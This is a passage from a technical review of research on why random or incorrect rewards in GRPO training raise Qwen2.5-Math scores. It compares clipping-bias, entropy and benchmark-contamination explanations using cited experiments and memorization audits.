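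Other Qwen models are the clearest reason for this caution. Qwen2.5-7B improved by using less code. Under the rewards that changed its strategy, which included incorrect labels, 93.9% of its average gain came from questions it switched from code to words. Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote code before training, yet it gained from every non-random reward. These results rule out more code as the general cause, though they are compatible with the broader claim that training shifts a model toward whichever of its existing methods works best.

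That broader claim is plausible when the reward carries some information about the answer, but it is harder to apply to random rewards, which don't depend on whether a method works. If random rewards only amplify the most common habit, Qwen2.5-7B should use even more code and score the same or worse. But Wu and colleagues found that random rewards raised its MATH-500 score from 40.8% to 57.5%. That 16.7-point gain is too large to dismiss, though they used DAPO instead of standard GRPO, which may matter.

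The same study found gains in a Llama model outside mathematics. On the Operation questions in KOR-Bench, random rewards raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 60.4% to 69.2%, and incorrect labels raised it to 70.0%. Both lowered its MATH-500 score by about six points. Wu and colleagues explain this the same way they explain their one-example results, saying the model was already capable at the KOR-Bench task but not at MATH-500. That explanation doesn't require any particular habit and also covers Qwen2.5-Math, but it doesn't explain what the random updates change in a model that was already fairly good.

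## Why updates from a random reward do not cancel out

If a fair coin decides the reward, right and wrong answers are equally likely to be rewarded, so the effects should cancel over a long training run. Shao and colleagues point out that they don't fail to cancel just because most of the model's answers, and therefore most of the rewarded ones, are right. GRPO compares each reward with the group average, so it penalizes the answers that get no reward. If 12 of 16 answers are right, the coin rewards about six right answers and two wrong ones, and penalizes about the same number of each.

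### The expected update is zero

Write π(y) for the probability that the model gives answer y, and ∇ for the gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters to raise a quantity fastest. Without the clip term, the argument takes three lines:

1. The expected update is E[A ∇log π(y)], the average over rollouts of the advantage times the direction that makes the rollout more likely.
2. The coin ignores the answer, so A and y are independent and the average splits into E[A] × E[∇log π(y)].
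3. The advantages in a group add up to zero and every rollout has the same chance of each value, so E[A] = 0 and the product is zero.

This holds for any reward probability, but only as an average over all possible coin tosses. In any one batch, some answers earn a reward and others don't, so the model still moves in a direction that depends on luck.

A random reward could therefore change a model in two ways. The real algorithm may contain something that the three lines omit and that pushes every run in the same direction. Or a single run may drift, because its random updates rarely sum to exactly zero.

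### What the clip term leaves behind

Shao and colleagues' explanation is of the first kind. In their runs, the model writes 1,024 answers and the training program then makes eight updates from them. By the second update, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers, so GRPO weights each token by a probability ratio:

ρ = π_new(token) / π_old(token)

A token that had probability 0.50 when the model wrote it and now has 0.55 has a ratio of 1.1. For each token, GRPO maximizes

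min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. These runs use ε = 0.2, so the range is 0.8 to 1.2. A token with a positive advantage gets no further upward push once its ratio passes 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage gets no further downward push once its ratio falls below 0.8. Clipping does not reduce updates that push a ratio back toward the range.

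Let μ be the average upward push from positive advantages, P(A > 0) × E[A | A > 0]. Since E[A] = 0, the average downward push from negative advantages is also μ. (For a fair coin and groups of 16, μ is about 0.48.) Clipping removes one of the two pushes whenever the ratio is outside the range:

| Token's ratio | From positive advantages | From negative advantages | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | +μ | 0 | +μ |
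| Between 0.8 and 1.2 | +μ | −μ | 0 |
| Above 1.2 | 0 | −μ | −μ |

Shao and colleagues call this remainder the clipping bias. It pulls a token back toward its old probability after a large move in either direction, but the upper limit only affects tokens with an old probability below about 0.83. A token with an old probability of 0.9 would have a ceiling of 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. No probability can exceed 1, so clipping never stops this token from rising, though the bias can still pull it back up if it falls below 0.72. A token with an old probability of 0.02 reaches its ceiling at 0.024.

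The two limits are not quite symmetrical for unlikely tokens either. On a logarithmic scale, the upper limit is 0.18 away and the lower one 0.22, so a random movement reaches the upper limit sooner. The corrective push also grows with the token's current probability, so it is about 1.5 times as strong at the upper limit as at the lower one. Unlikely tokens should therefore lose a little probability to likely ones on average.

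The DAPO paper, which introduced the GRPO variant that Wu and colleagues used, had described a similar effect with correct rewards. In a passage that Lambert quotes in his Interconnects post, it says that the upper limit holds down the probability of unlikely "exploration" tokens, and that the sampled answers in some groups become nearly identical. The paper's remedy, Clip-Higher, raises the upper limit.

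Shao and colleagues' measurements agree with this part of the theory. During random-reward training, the average probability of the tokens in the model's own answers rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it. But strengthening a model's habits raises its score only if those habits tend to produce correct answers. For Qwen2.5-Math, Shao and colleagues' main candidate for such a habit is code reasoning.

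### Runs with clipping removed or avoided

Shao and colleagues tested the explanation by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and no effective clipping, in three ways:

- They deleted the clip term from the loss and kept eight updates per batch.
- They made one update from all 1,024 answers. The model is then still the one that wrote the answers, so every ratio is 1 and clipping never applies.
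- They had the model write only 128 answers at a time and made one update from those, with the same effect on the ratios.

With standard clipping, the model gained about 21 points. None of the runs without clipping improved robustly over 650 steps, and their code use did not rise as it had with clipping.

Repeating the runs with other random seeds gave less clear results. The clipped runs improved consistently, and the runs with a single update per batch stayed within a steady range. The runs with the clip term deleted varied widely. They showed no meaningful gain on average, but some reached high scores, so a model can improve a great deal under random rewards without any clipping.

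The steadiness of the single-update runs is weaker evidence than it looks, because they made only one-eighth as many updates per step as the standard run. After 650 steps, they had made as many updates as the standard run makes in about 81 steps. If each update moves the model a similar distance in a random direction, one-eighth as many updates will move it only about a third as far. The two steady settings therefore avoided clipping but also reduced the chance of random drift. The one setting that removed only the clip term gave erratic results.

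In *Heuristics Considered Harmful* (2025), Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared several algorithms under random rewards. Performance stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, which omit some of the techniques in PPO and GRPO, but could rise or fall considerably with PPO and GRPO themselves. In a toy "bandit" problem, where a learner repeatedly chooses between options and no language model is involved, GRPO drifted toward the options it was initially more likely to choose. REINFORCE, the plain policy-gradient method, did not. This supports the claim that GRPO favors existing preferences. It gives less support to the claim that random rewards reliably improve reasoning, since scores could also fall.

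### Chen et al.'s case against clipping

Chen et al. accept that random rewards can raise scores but deny that clipping is the reason. As part of their argument, they split GRPO's objective for one answer into the sum without clipping and the correction made by the upper clipping limit. In their Qwen2.5-Math-7B runs, clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%. From these rates, they calculate that for answers of 4,096 tokens the unclipped sum is at least 17 times as large as the correction, and they conclude that clipping provides no meaningful signal.

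The bound compares the sizes of the two parts but not their directions. The large part comes from random rewards, so its direction varies and it mostly cancels, while a small push that always points the same way adds up. After n updates, random updates move a model about √n update-lengths from its start, and a steady push one-seventeenth as large moves it n/17. The steady push overtakes the random updates after about 17², or 290, updates, which the standard run makes in about 37 training steps. A ratio of 17 is therefore not enough to rule out the clipping explanation, though this doesn't establish it either, because the real correction may be much smaller than the bound allows and may not always point the same way.

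Chen et al.'s experiments are a more serious problem for the clipping explanation. They trained the same model on DeepScaleR with random rewards, and report that the score often improved without clipping and could decline with it. They also tightened the clip range from 0.2 to 0.15 and 0.1, with six runs at each setting. If clipping produced the gains, tighter clipping should have changed them, but at every setting some runs failed and the successful ones ended near 70% on MATH-500. Tighter clipping mainly made the successful runs more alike.

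Chen et al. think that clipping acts on the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability:

H = −Σ p log p

A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and one split 90–10 has an entropy of 0.33. In the runs with random rewards, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

The rise without clipping shows another gap in the three-line argument. Random pushes average to zero, but they can still change entropy on average. For example, any push makes a 50–50 choice less even, which lowers its entropy. For a two-way choice, Chen et al. calculate that unclipped random updates lower entropy on average when the likelier option has a probability below about 0.82, and raise it when that probability is higher. They sampled Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to 500 training questions and found that 358 were in the range where entropy should rise. The effect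 is small for each update because it depends on the square of the step size, and it doesn't show whether the answers get better.

Accuracy did not reliably rise when entropy fell. When Chen et al. replaced DeepScaleR with harder problems from past AIME papers, clipping still lowered the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but accuracy fluctuated without improving much. Without clipping, entropy rose, and some runs improved while others got worse. Chen et al. conclude that entropy has no direct causal effect on performance, which is reasonable given these runs. Entropy could still matter in combination with what the model tends to write.

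### Which models gain from a coin toss

Chen et al. propose that a model's accuracy on the training problems decides whether it can gain. In their reward-misalignment model, G is the number of answers in a group and n is the number that are right. They add up how far the right answers' rewards stand above the group average, first with correct rewards and then with a fair coin, and call the difference the damage. On average the damage is n(G − n)/G, and its variance is n(G − n)/(4G). For groups of 16, the formulas give:

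| Right answers | Wrong answers rewarded, on average | Average damage | Standard deviation of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3.00 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 4 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 2.5 | 3.44 | 0.93 |
| 14 | 1 | 1.75 | 0.66 |

A more accurate model gives fewer wrong answers that could receive a random reward, and once more than half its answers are right, the average damage shrinks as accuracy rises. Chen et al. argue that stronger models are therefore more likely to improve, and that their scores should fluctuate less during training.

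The mathematical model doesn't explain why the average score would go up. With correct rewards, the right answers' total advantage before scaling is also n(G − n)/G, which equals the average damage. Coin-flip rewards therefore remove the whole signal on average, for strong and weak models alike. A strong model loses less only because its signal was smaller to begin with. The formula is also symmetrical, so a model with 4 right answers out of 16 suffers the same average damage as one with 12. The predicted standard deviation falls only slightly, from 1.00 to 0.93, as accuracy rises from 50% to about 70%. The mathematical model also can't explain the OLMo 2 result from *Probe with Participation Trophies*, where two versions trained on identical rollouts and random rewards changed by different amounts.

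They also trained other models on random rewards. Without clipping, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and its score collapsed. With clipping, it improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. QwQ-32B also improved steadily at first when trained on the AIME problems. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains.

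These results are good evidence that the effect isn't limited to Qwen2.5-Math. They are weaker evidence about other families, because QwQ is also an Alibaba model, which leaves only one Llama model. That model writes long chains of reasoning, and Chen et al. capped its answers at 8,192 tokens, so some of the gain could come from finishing more answers within the limit. Chen et al. also contradict themselves about contamination. They say that the Llama model's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, but in an appendix they describe Llama as a family with no reported contamination. So the result doesn't show whether random rewards help a model that has never seen the test.

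### Bias, luck and differences in set-up

The three groups used different settings, summarized here from Chen et al. and the groups' own accounts:

| | Shao and colleagues | Chen et al. | Oertell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | DeepScaleR | DeepScaleR | MATH |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Batch size | 128 | 128 | 64 |
| GRPO with clipping | Consistent gains | Some runs gain, others fail | Scores rise or fall |
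| GRPO without clipping | No gain on average, high variance | Often gains | – |

Oertell and colleagues' results are the easiest to reconcile with the others. They used a learning rate one-fifth as large, which moves the model less at each update and should make clipping rarer. They also limited answers to 1,024 tokens, which may be too short for long solutions.

The disagreement between Shao et al. and Chen et al. is harder to explain, because Chen et al. say they matched every setting except the prompt. They say the earlier study left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box. But Shao et al. say they used Qwen's official prompt, and the wording they print includes that instruction. The two prompts may still differ in wording or layout, which can affect scores. When Shao et al. tried five prompts on the untrained model, its MATH-500 scores ranged from 49.4% to 68.8%. After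 training, three of the prompts led to similar scores, much as Liu et al. found with their templates.

The training software could also matter. Chen et al. used a package called verl, and how often clipping applies depends on details such as how many updates follow each batch of answers. Two runs with the same clip range may therefore have had different amounts of clipping.

Luck may account for more of the disagreement than any of these settings. An average bias should show up in most seeds and survive averaging, whereas chance drift should produce large gains in some runs and failures in others, even when the settings are identical. If unclipped runs succeeded half the time, a group that tried six seeds would have an 11% chance of at least five successes and an 11% chance of at most one, so two careful groups could report opposite results.

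Both groups saw large gains in some runs without clipping, so it is fairly safe to conclude that clipping isn't necessary for a gain. It is less clear whether clipping makes the gain dependable, because Shao et al.'s seeds suggest it does and Chen et al.'s failed runs suggest it doesn't. Settling this would take many more seeds in one code base, with the share of clipped tokens recorded and the number of updates held constant.

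Chance drift alone also has a weakness as an explanation, because it should lower scores about as often as it raises them. It would raise them more often if the untrained model were performing well below its ability, because more of the possible changes would then help than hurt. Qwen2.5-Math-7B fits this description, since it scores 69.0% on MATH-500 before training when prompted with only the question, close to the 70% where Chen et al.'s successful runs ended.

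### Raising and lowering entropy without a reward

Some experiments remove the reward altogether and train only on entropy. In one, 20 steps of training with only an entropy bonus raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 63.4%. Wang and colleagues report similar improvements from this method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

Other groups did the opposite, lowering entropy, and also reported gains. Chen et al. describe two such studies from 2025. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal et al. lowered the entropy of each token without checking any answers, and saw substantial improvements. They argue that greater confidence brings out reasoning ability the model already has. In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao et al. used a single unlabeled problem, and reasoning also improved.

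These results are hard to reconcile with any theory in which entropy itself determines the score. Cui et al. fitted performance R to entropy H using R = −a exp(H) + b, where a and b are positive. This formula predicts that performance improves as entropy falls, up to a ceiling of b − a at zero entropy. It may describe ordinary training with correct rewards, but it predicts the wrong direction of change for Wang and colleagues' 20 steps and for Chen et al.'s successful unclipped runs.

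A better explanation is that raising and lowering entropy fix different faults in an undertrained model. A model stuck in a loop puts nearly all its probability on one next token at each step, because it is copying what it has just written. Raising entropy spreads that probability over more tokens, which can let the model escape the loop and finish its answer. This would fit Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which often repeats itself, and it is consistent with Wang and colleagues' suspicion that the gain is mostly format repair.

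Lowering entropy can help a model that picks its tokens partly at random, because the model becomes less likely to make a mistake in the middle of a good solution. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being a fatal mistake, a 500-token solution has a 61% chance of avoiding one. Halving the chance of a mistake per token raises this to 78% without the model learning any mathematics.

This can't be the whole mechanism, because Wang and colleagues tested on MATH-500 at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely token. Making that token even more likely would not change any answers. To change the score, training has to change which token is most likely at some points in the answer. A small change can be enough if it comes early, for example in how the solution begins.

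Both kinds of repair also have limits that match the results. Too much entropy turns the output into nonsense, as it did in Wang and colleagues' longer run. If entropy is too low, the model becomes even more likely to give the answers it already gives most often, including wrong ones, which may be why Chen et al.'s clipped runs on AIME problems did not improve.

On this account, a random reward can help by either route, depending on whether it happens to raise or lower the model's entropy and on what was wrong with the model at the start. The account also predicts small gains for models whose initial problems earlier training has already fixed, which fits the Qwen Instruct models. R1-Distill-Llama-8B fits less well because it gained 11 points despite earlier post-training, unless the limit on answer length had lowered its starting score.

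The entropy results don't show whether the answers brought out this way come from reasoning or memory. A memorized solution is also a sequence of very likely tokens, so strengthening the model's existing preferences could make it recite that solution more reliably.

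## Tests for memorized benchmark problems

If contamination explains the gains, random or wrong rewards only make Qwen2.5-Math more likely to recall test problems from its earlier training, so the gains should disappear on benchmarks that were not in that training data.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* argues that Qwen2.5-Math's gains come from memorized benchmark problems, not from the model being so good at mathematics that even noisy updates help it. If mathematical skill explained the gains, the model should improve on new problems as well as old ones. Only Alibaba can search the model's training data, so outside researchers have had to rely on indirect evidence.

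### Completing a problem from part of its text

The study cut each test problem to the first 80%, 60% or 40% of its text and had the model continue from there, with no chat template. It used two measures:

- **Partial-prompt completion rate.** The share of problems for which the model's continuation exactly matches the missing text. (The study also gives a softer score, ROUGE-L, based on the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in order.)
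- **Partial-prompt answer accuracy.** The share of problems for which the continuation contains the correct final answer, although the model never saw the whole question.

One MATH-500 problem is to find how many integers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. When given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word and correctly answered 7. Llama3.1-8B continued the same words with a different question, about numbers of divisors, and answered it incorrectly.

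The table gives completion rates for prompts containing 60% of a problem's text. LiveMathBench is a collection of recent problems. The version used here dates from May 2025, eight months after Qwen2.5-Math came out.

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
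| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some endings are easy to guess, so a model can complete a problem it hasn't memorized. Given the first 80% of the text, Llama3.1-8B restored the rest for 17.8% of MATH-500 problems and for three of the 30 problems on AIME 2025, which it can't have seen. Shorter prompts are therefore better evidence of memorization. Given only 40% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still restored 39.2% of MATH-500 problems, while Llama restored 0.6%.

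The 2024 and 2025 AIME exams make a good comparison because their problems have the same style and length. Given 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B restored six problems from 2024 and none from 2025. If both years were equally easy to restore, the chance that all six would come from 2024 would be about 1.2%. Together with the MATH-500 figures, this is strong evidence that the model's training data contained many of the older problems. Older tests are not always memorized, however. Minerva Math dates from 2022, but the model restored only one of its 272 problems.

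### From a stored question to a stored answer

Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of MATH-500 problems when given 60% of the text, about three-quarters of its 72.2% score with the full text. Llama3.1-8B scored 2.4% with the partial text, but it is a poor comparison because it scored only 1.6% with the full text. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct is a fairer comparison. It scored 43.6% with the full text and 15.0% with the partial text, or about a third of its full-text score.

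Over 16 attempts, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 18.3% on AIME 2024 with the full questions and 14.2% with only 40% of the text. On AIME 2025, it averaged 6.9% with the full questions and 0% with 40% of the text. Most of its AIME 2024 score therefore didn't depend on having the full question.

A rough calculation suggests that the model did more than restore questions from memory and solve them by ordinary reasoning, though it could have solved the problem about 2²⁴ that way, since that problem is not very hard. Given 40% of each question's text, the model restored 39.2% of the MATH-500 questions exactly. If it then solved those at its usual rate of 72.2%, it would get about 28% of the test right, but it got 41.2%. Part of the difference may come from near-exact restorations, and part may arise because memorized problems tend to be easier. The rest would have to come from stored solutions or lucky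 guesses.

Some of the correct continuations contained coherent solution steps and Python code that the model never ran. The study takes this as a sign that the training data included benchmark problems with worked solutions. If so, some of the code reasoning that Shao and colleagues observed may be recalled from training data, and the code and contamination explanations would overlap.

A low completion rate doesn't prove that a model is clean. The same audit of Qwen3, a later generation of Qwen models, gave these MATH-500 results from 60% of the text:

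| Model | Exact completion | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 21.8% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 32.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 43.6% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, after post-training | 5.8% | 21.4% |

Completion rises with size among the base models, as expected if larger models store more text. Post-training probably taught Qwen3-8B-Base to respond to a fragment instead of continuing it, and is unlikely to have erased most of the text the model had stored.

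### What the Qwen developers concede

According to Chen et al., the technical report on Qwen2.5-Math acknowledges possible contamination because the training and test halves of MATH contain very similar problems. The audit's results suggest more direct contamination than that. Practice on a similar problem could help a model find an answer, but it wouldn't normally let the model reproduce the exact wording of a test question from its first few words.

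Chen et al. also argue that DeepScaleR, the collection they used for training with random rewards, doesn't overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's training data, because it draws on AMC, AIME and two other sources, none of which is among the data sets that the technical report names. This isn't very reassuring, because the model also trained on a huge quantity of web pages and exam questions, which could easily include past AMC and AIME exams. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also cites one of the named data sets, NuminaMath, as the source of its own AMC and AIME problems.

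### Training on random arithmetic

The audit shows that the model has stored many test problems, but not that this storage produces the gains from spurious rewards. To test that, the *Reasoning or Memorization?* team needed problems that no model could have seen. They wrote a generator of arithmetic expressions, which they call RandomCalculation. It works as follows:

1. Start with a stock of simple terms: whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them.
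2. To build an expression with n steps, pick two shorter expressions whose steps add up to n − 1.
3. Join them with a randomly chosen addition, subtraction, multiplication or division sign, which supplies the last step.

One five-step problem is

45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81²

and its answer is 8586.00036544592. The team made 1,000 problems of each length from one step to twenty. With the chat template, the untrained Qwen2.5 models did steadily worse as the number of steps grew, which is what one would expect of a model that calculates and doesn't recall.

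An exact match with so many decimal places is very rare, so the usual reward of 1 or 0 would almost never be 1. The team replaced it with a sliding scale. If a is the model's answer and b the correct one, the reward is

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On the problem above, an answer of 8586 would earn 0.9998. An answer of 8500 would lose the first half-point completely but only 0.005 of the second, for a reward of about 0.495.

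The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on five-step and ten-step problems, using 700 of each for training and 300 for testing. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and passed its best result from 16 attempts before training. With random rewards or wrong majority-vote labels, it either did not improve or made small, unstable gains, which mostly disappeared on the ten-step problems. The team attributes these small gains to format. With inverted rewards, which are higher for worse answers, performance quickly collapsed. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct improved only with correct rewards, and it never passed its own best-of-16 result from before training.

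The study concludes that this rules out strong mathematical ability as the explanation and leaves contamination. Ruling out mathematical ability is better supported than attributing the gains to contamination. If random rewards made Qwen2.5-Math better at mathematics in general, its arithmetic should have improved somewhat. But besides being new, the arithmetic problems state which operations to perform, while the competition problems in MATH-500 require the solver to find a method. If random rewards help by shifting the model toward a better method, they would have little to improve in arithmetic.

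The experiment also changed both the training and test problems. Shao and colleagues trained on competition problems and tested on different ones, while the arithmetic runs used arithmetic expressions for both. The arithmetic score measures closeness to the correct answer, so it isn't comparable to a percentage of right answers. A tighter test would keep the original training run and change only the age of the test problems.

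The arithmetic result is weak evidence against the code explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B can predict the output of short programs to many decimal places, so more code reasoning seems likely to help with arithmetic. But the study doesn't report how often the model wrote code on these problems.

The study also compared the model's responses before and after training with random rewards. Their ROUGE-L similarity was 0.601 on MATH-500 and about 0.25 on both sets of arithmetic problems. The team interprets the high similarity on MATH-500 as a sign of retrieval, but this is weak evidence, because a model that solves familiar kinds of problem the same way each time would also write similar answers before and after training. The high probability the model gives to the numbers in its MATH-500 answers is weak evidence too, because a number that follows directly from the previous line of working is easy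 to predict even without memorization.

### The same exam a year apart

The original random-reward study includes a comparison closer to the tighter test. Shao and colleagues tested the same trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the second of which is newer than the model.

| Reward | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 15.3 points | Clearly the largest |
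| Format | 10.3 points | Between −0.4 and 4.5 points |
| Incorrect label | 10.2 points | Between −0.4 and 4.5 points |
| Random | 10.2 points | Between −0.4 and 4.5 points |

(The paper gives a single range for all the rewards other than ground truth on AIME 2025.)

Spurious rewards produced two-thirds of the gain from correct rewards on the 2024 exam, but little or no gain on the 2025 exam, where correct rewards were clearly better. This pattern fits the contamination explanation well, and the objection about arithmetic doesn't apply because both exams require the same kind of mathematics.

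The weakness of this comparison is that each exam has only 30 questions. The gap between the two years is 6 to 11 points, or about two or three questions. If the effect of training on the model's success rate varies across questions with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average change on one exam has a standard error of about 5.5 points, and the difference between two exams has a standard error of nearly 8. Three spurious rewards showed the same pattern, but they were all tested on the same 60 questions, so they aren't three independent confirmations.

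The 2025 exam may also have been harder for small models. In the audit, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 5.4% on AIME 2024 and 0.4% on AIME 2025. A model that can solve almost none of the problems has less existing ability for a random reward to bring out. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct averaged 12.3% and 10.4%, so the two exams appear to have been about equally hard for a model that had finished its post-training. The AIME comparison is therefore suggestive but not conclusive, although it agrees with the completion audit, which is much less affected by chance.

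### Signs of recall inside the model

If training with spurious rewards makes a model recall solutions, the change might be visible in its internal calculations. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this change in the copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that Shao and colleagues had trained on incorrect labels.

They began with perplexity, which measures how surprised a model is by a text:

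perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p)

T is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave each one. A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token, and a perplexity of 4 means it was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

During training, the model's perplexity on the correct MATH-500 answers fell, while its perplexity on the full text, including the questions, rose. Yan and colleagues call this the perplexity paradox. They think the model was getting worse at language while forming a shortcut from the question to a stored answer. Perplexity stayed high on LiveMathBench. Both measures rose on every test for Llama3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B.

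The fall in perplexity on the answers is notable because the training labels were wrong answers to other problems, so the rewards didn't favor these answers. But a model that had become better at solving MATH-500 problems would probably also give the right answers more probability. The rise in perplexity on the full text is weaker evidence of recall, since reinforcement learning doesn't train a model to keep predicting exam questions well. Recall would produce this perplexity result, but the result alone can't distinguish recall from skill.

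### The layers said to trigger recall

Qwen2.5-Math-7B passes text through 28 successive layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which many researchers think stores facts. Yan and colleagues tried to find the layers where recall begins.

For this they used questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterward, which they call leaked. This label could mislead, because the definition doesn't require the model to have memorized the question. A question would also count as leaked if, before training, the model repeated itself until it reached its output limit and, after training, it finished its answer correctly.

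The researchers ran the untrained model with its internal values at one layer replaced by those of the trained model, a technique called patching, and measured how much of the improvement returned. Replacing MLP values restored far more than replacing attention values. Recovery stayed high through layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. In a separate measurement, the MLPs' contribution to the output peaked around layers 21 and 22. A simple classifier was best at telling leaked questions from ones the model always got right when it used layer 20. From these and similar results, Yan and colleagues conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger recall, and that the layers from 21 on adapt to the signal and carry it to the output.

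An example from Yan and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell recall from calculation. The question gives the solution of −4 < 2(x − 1) < 8 as a < x < b and asks for a + b, which is 4. In one sample, the trained model answered 4. In another, it wrote a program that didn't add 1 to the upper bound, and it answered 3, which is what that program would have printed. Yet the MLPs in layers 23 to 25 still pushed the output toward 4. Yan and colleagues interpret this as a stored answer that didn't reach the output. They may be right, and the push certainly didn't come from the program's output. But 4 also appears in the working as the uncorrected upper bound, and the question is easy enough that the model might have calculated the answer without the program.

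Restoring weights to their values from before training is a more direct test. When Yan and colleagues did this for the MLP weights in layers 18 to 20, accuracy on the leaked MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%. Restoring layers 21 and 22 instead lowered accuracy by 6 points. Accuracy hardly changed on questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training.

So these layers do contribute to the improvement, but the experiment leaves two difficulties:

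- The untrained model scored 78% on these same questions, although the definition says it got them wrong. Many must have been borderline questions that it could already answer under slightly different conditions. Borderline answers are easy to upset, so they might suffer more than secure ones from any change to the weights.
- The layers don't produce the gain on their own. On the leaked Minerva Math questions, the untrained model scored 50% and the trained one 88%. A model with trained weights only in layers 18 to 22 scored 46%.

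LiveMathBench helps with the first difficulty. The equivalent questions on that test stayed at 70% through all the changes, so the changes do not always hurt borderline answers. But the trained model solved only 21 of the test's 100 problems, so the comparison uses very few questions.

### Turning the signal up and down

Yan and colleagues also tried to control recall directly. In each layer, they chose the ten MLP neurons most active on a question, giving extra weight to neurons that promote the tokens in the correct answer. They multiplied those neurons' activity by a factor between 0 and 3. In layer 18, reducing the activity lowered accuracy on the contaminated tests by 3.8 points, and increasing it raised accuracy by 4.4. The changes had no consistent effect on the clean test.

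This shows that the neurons influence the answers, but the effect is small and the neurons were chosen using the correct answers. Amplifying neurons that promote the right answer might well raise a score even if the model had stored no solution. The evidence for layer 18 in particular is also weak. In the paper's results for all 28 layers, accuracy changes in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests a sample of about 40 questions, and several much earlier layers reach 55% or more at some setting.

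In a second version, the program halved the activity of 50 neurons only when a classifier at layer 19 flagged a question because it appeared leaked. After training, the model correctly answered 128 MATH-500 questions that it had previously got wrong. The classifier flagged 79 of them, and the intervention made the model get 19 of the 128 wrong again. The classifier flagged no questions on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, and the scores did not change.

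If the intervention blocks only recall, at least 19 of the 128 gains (15%) depended on recall. The share could be much higher, since halving 50 neurons may leave the model many other ways to retrieve a stored solution. The unchanged scores on the new tests are not evidence that the intervention spares real reasoning, because it was never applied to those questions. A better check would be to apply it to new problems that the model solves correctly.

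### Qwen3, Llama and OLMo

If these internal signs come from stored test problems, they should be absent from models that have not stored them. Yan and colleagues repeated several of the tests on other models after spurious-reward training:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing partial problems | Strong, and stronger after training on leaked questions | Present, but training changes it less | Low throughout |
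| Patching | High recovery, then a drop at layer 21 | Little recovery | Little recovery |
| MLP contribution | Peaks at layers 21–22 | Peaks at layer 33 | Rises steadily |

Llama and OLMo fit the account, but they improved little with these rewards, so patching had little gain to recover. Their results show that the pattern isn't a general effect of spurious rewards, but not whether it comes from memory or some other kind of improvement.

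Qwen3-8B would be more informative, because its scores rose substantially with incorrect labels. It shows some of the signs of recall but not the patching result, and Yan and colleagues think its memory plays a smaller part. A large gain with only weak signs of recall suggests that something besides recall also helped.

The results on Minerva Math are also hard to explain by recall alone. Yan and colleagues treat the benchmark as contaminated and chose it, along with MATH-500, because scores on these two changed most under spurious rewards. But in the audit, the model could restore only one Minerva Math problem from 60% of its text. The model might have stored the solutions without the exact questions, but better formatting or fewer unfinished answers seem at least as likely to explain the gain on this benchmark. Yan and colleagues found a small improvement even on LiveMathBench. They attribute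 it to format and to abilities the model already had, partly because the same questions improved under correct, incorrect and random rewards.

### Recall as a kind of elicitation

Recall is compatible with the view that spurious rewards bring out existing reasoning habits, although *Reasoning or Memorization?* presents it as an alternative. Reciting a stored solution is also a habit from pre-training, so it could be among the behaviors that Shao and colleagues think GRPO amplifies. *Reasoning or Memorization?* uses their clipping argument to explain why recall would become more common.

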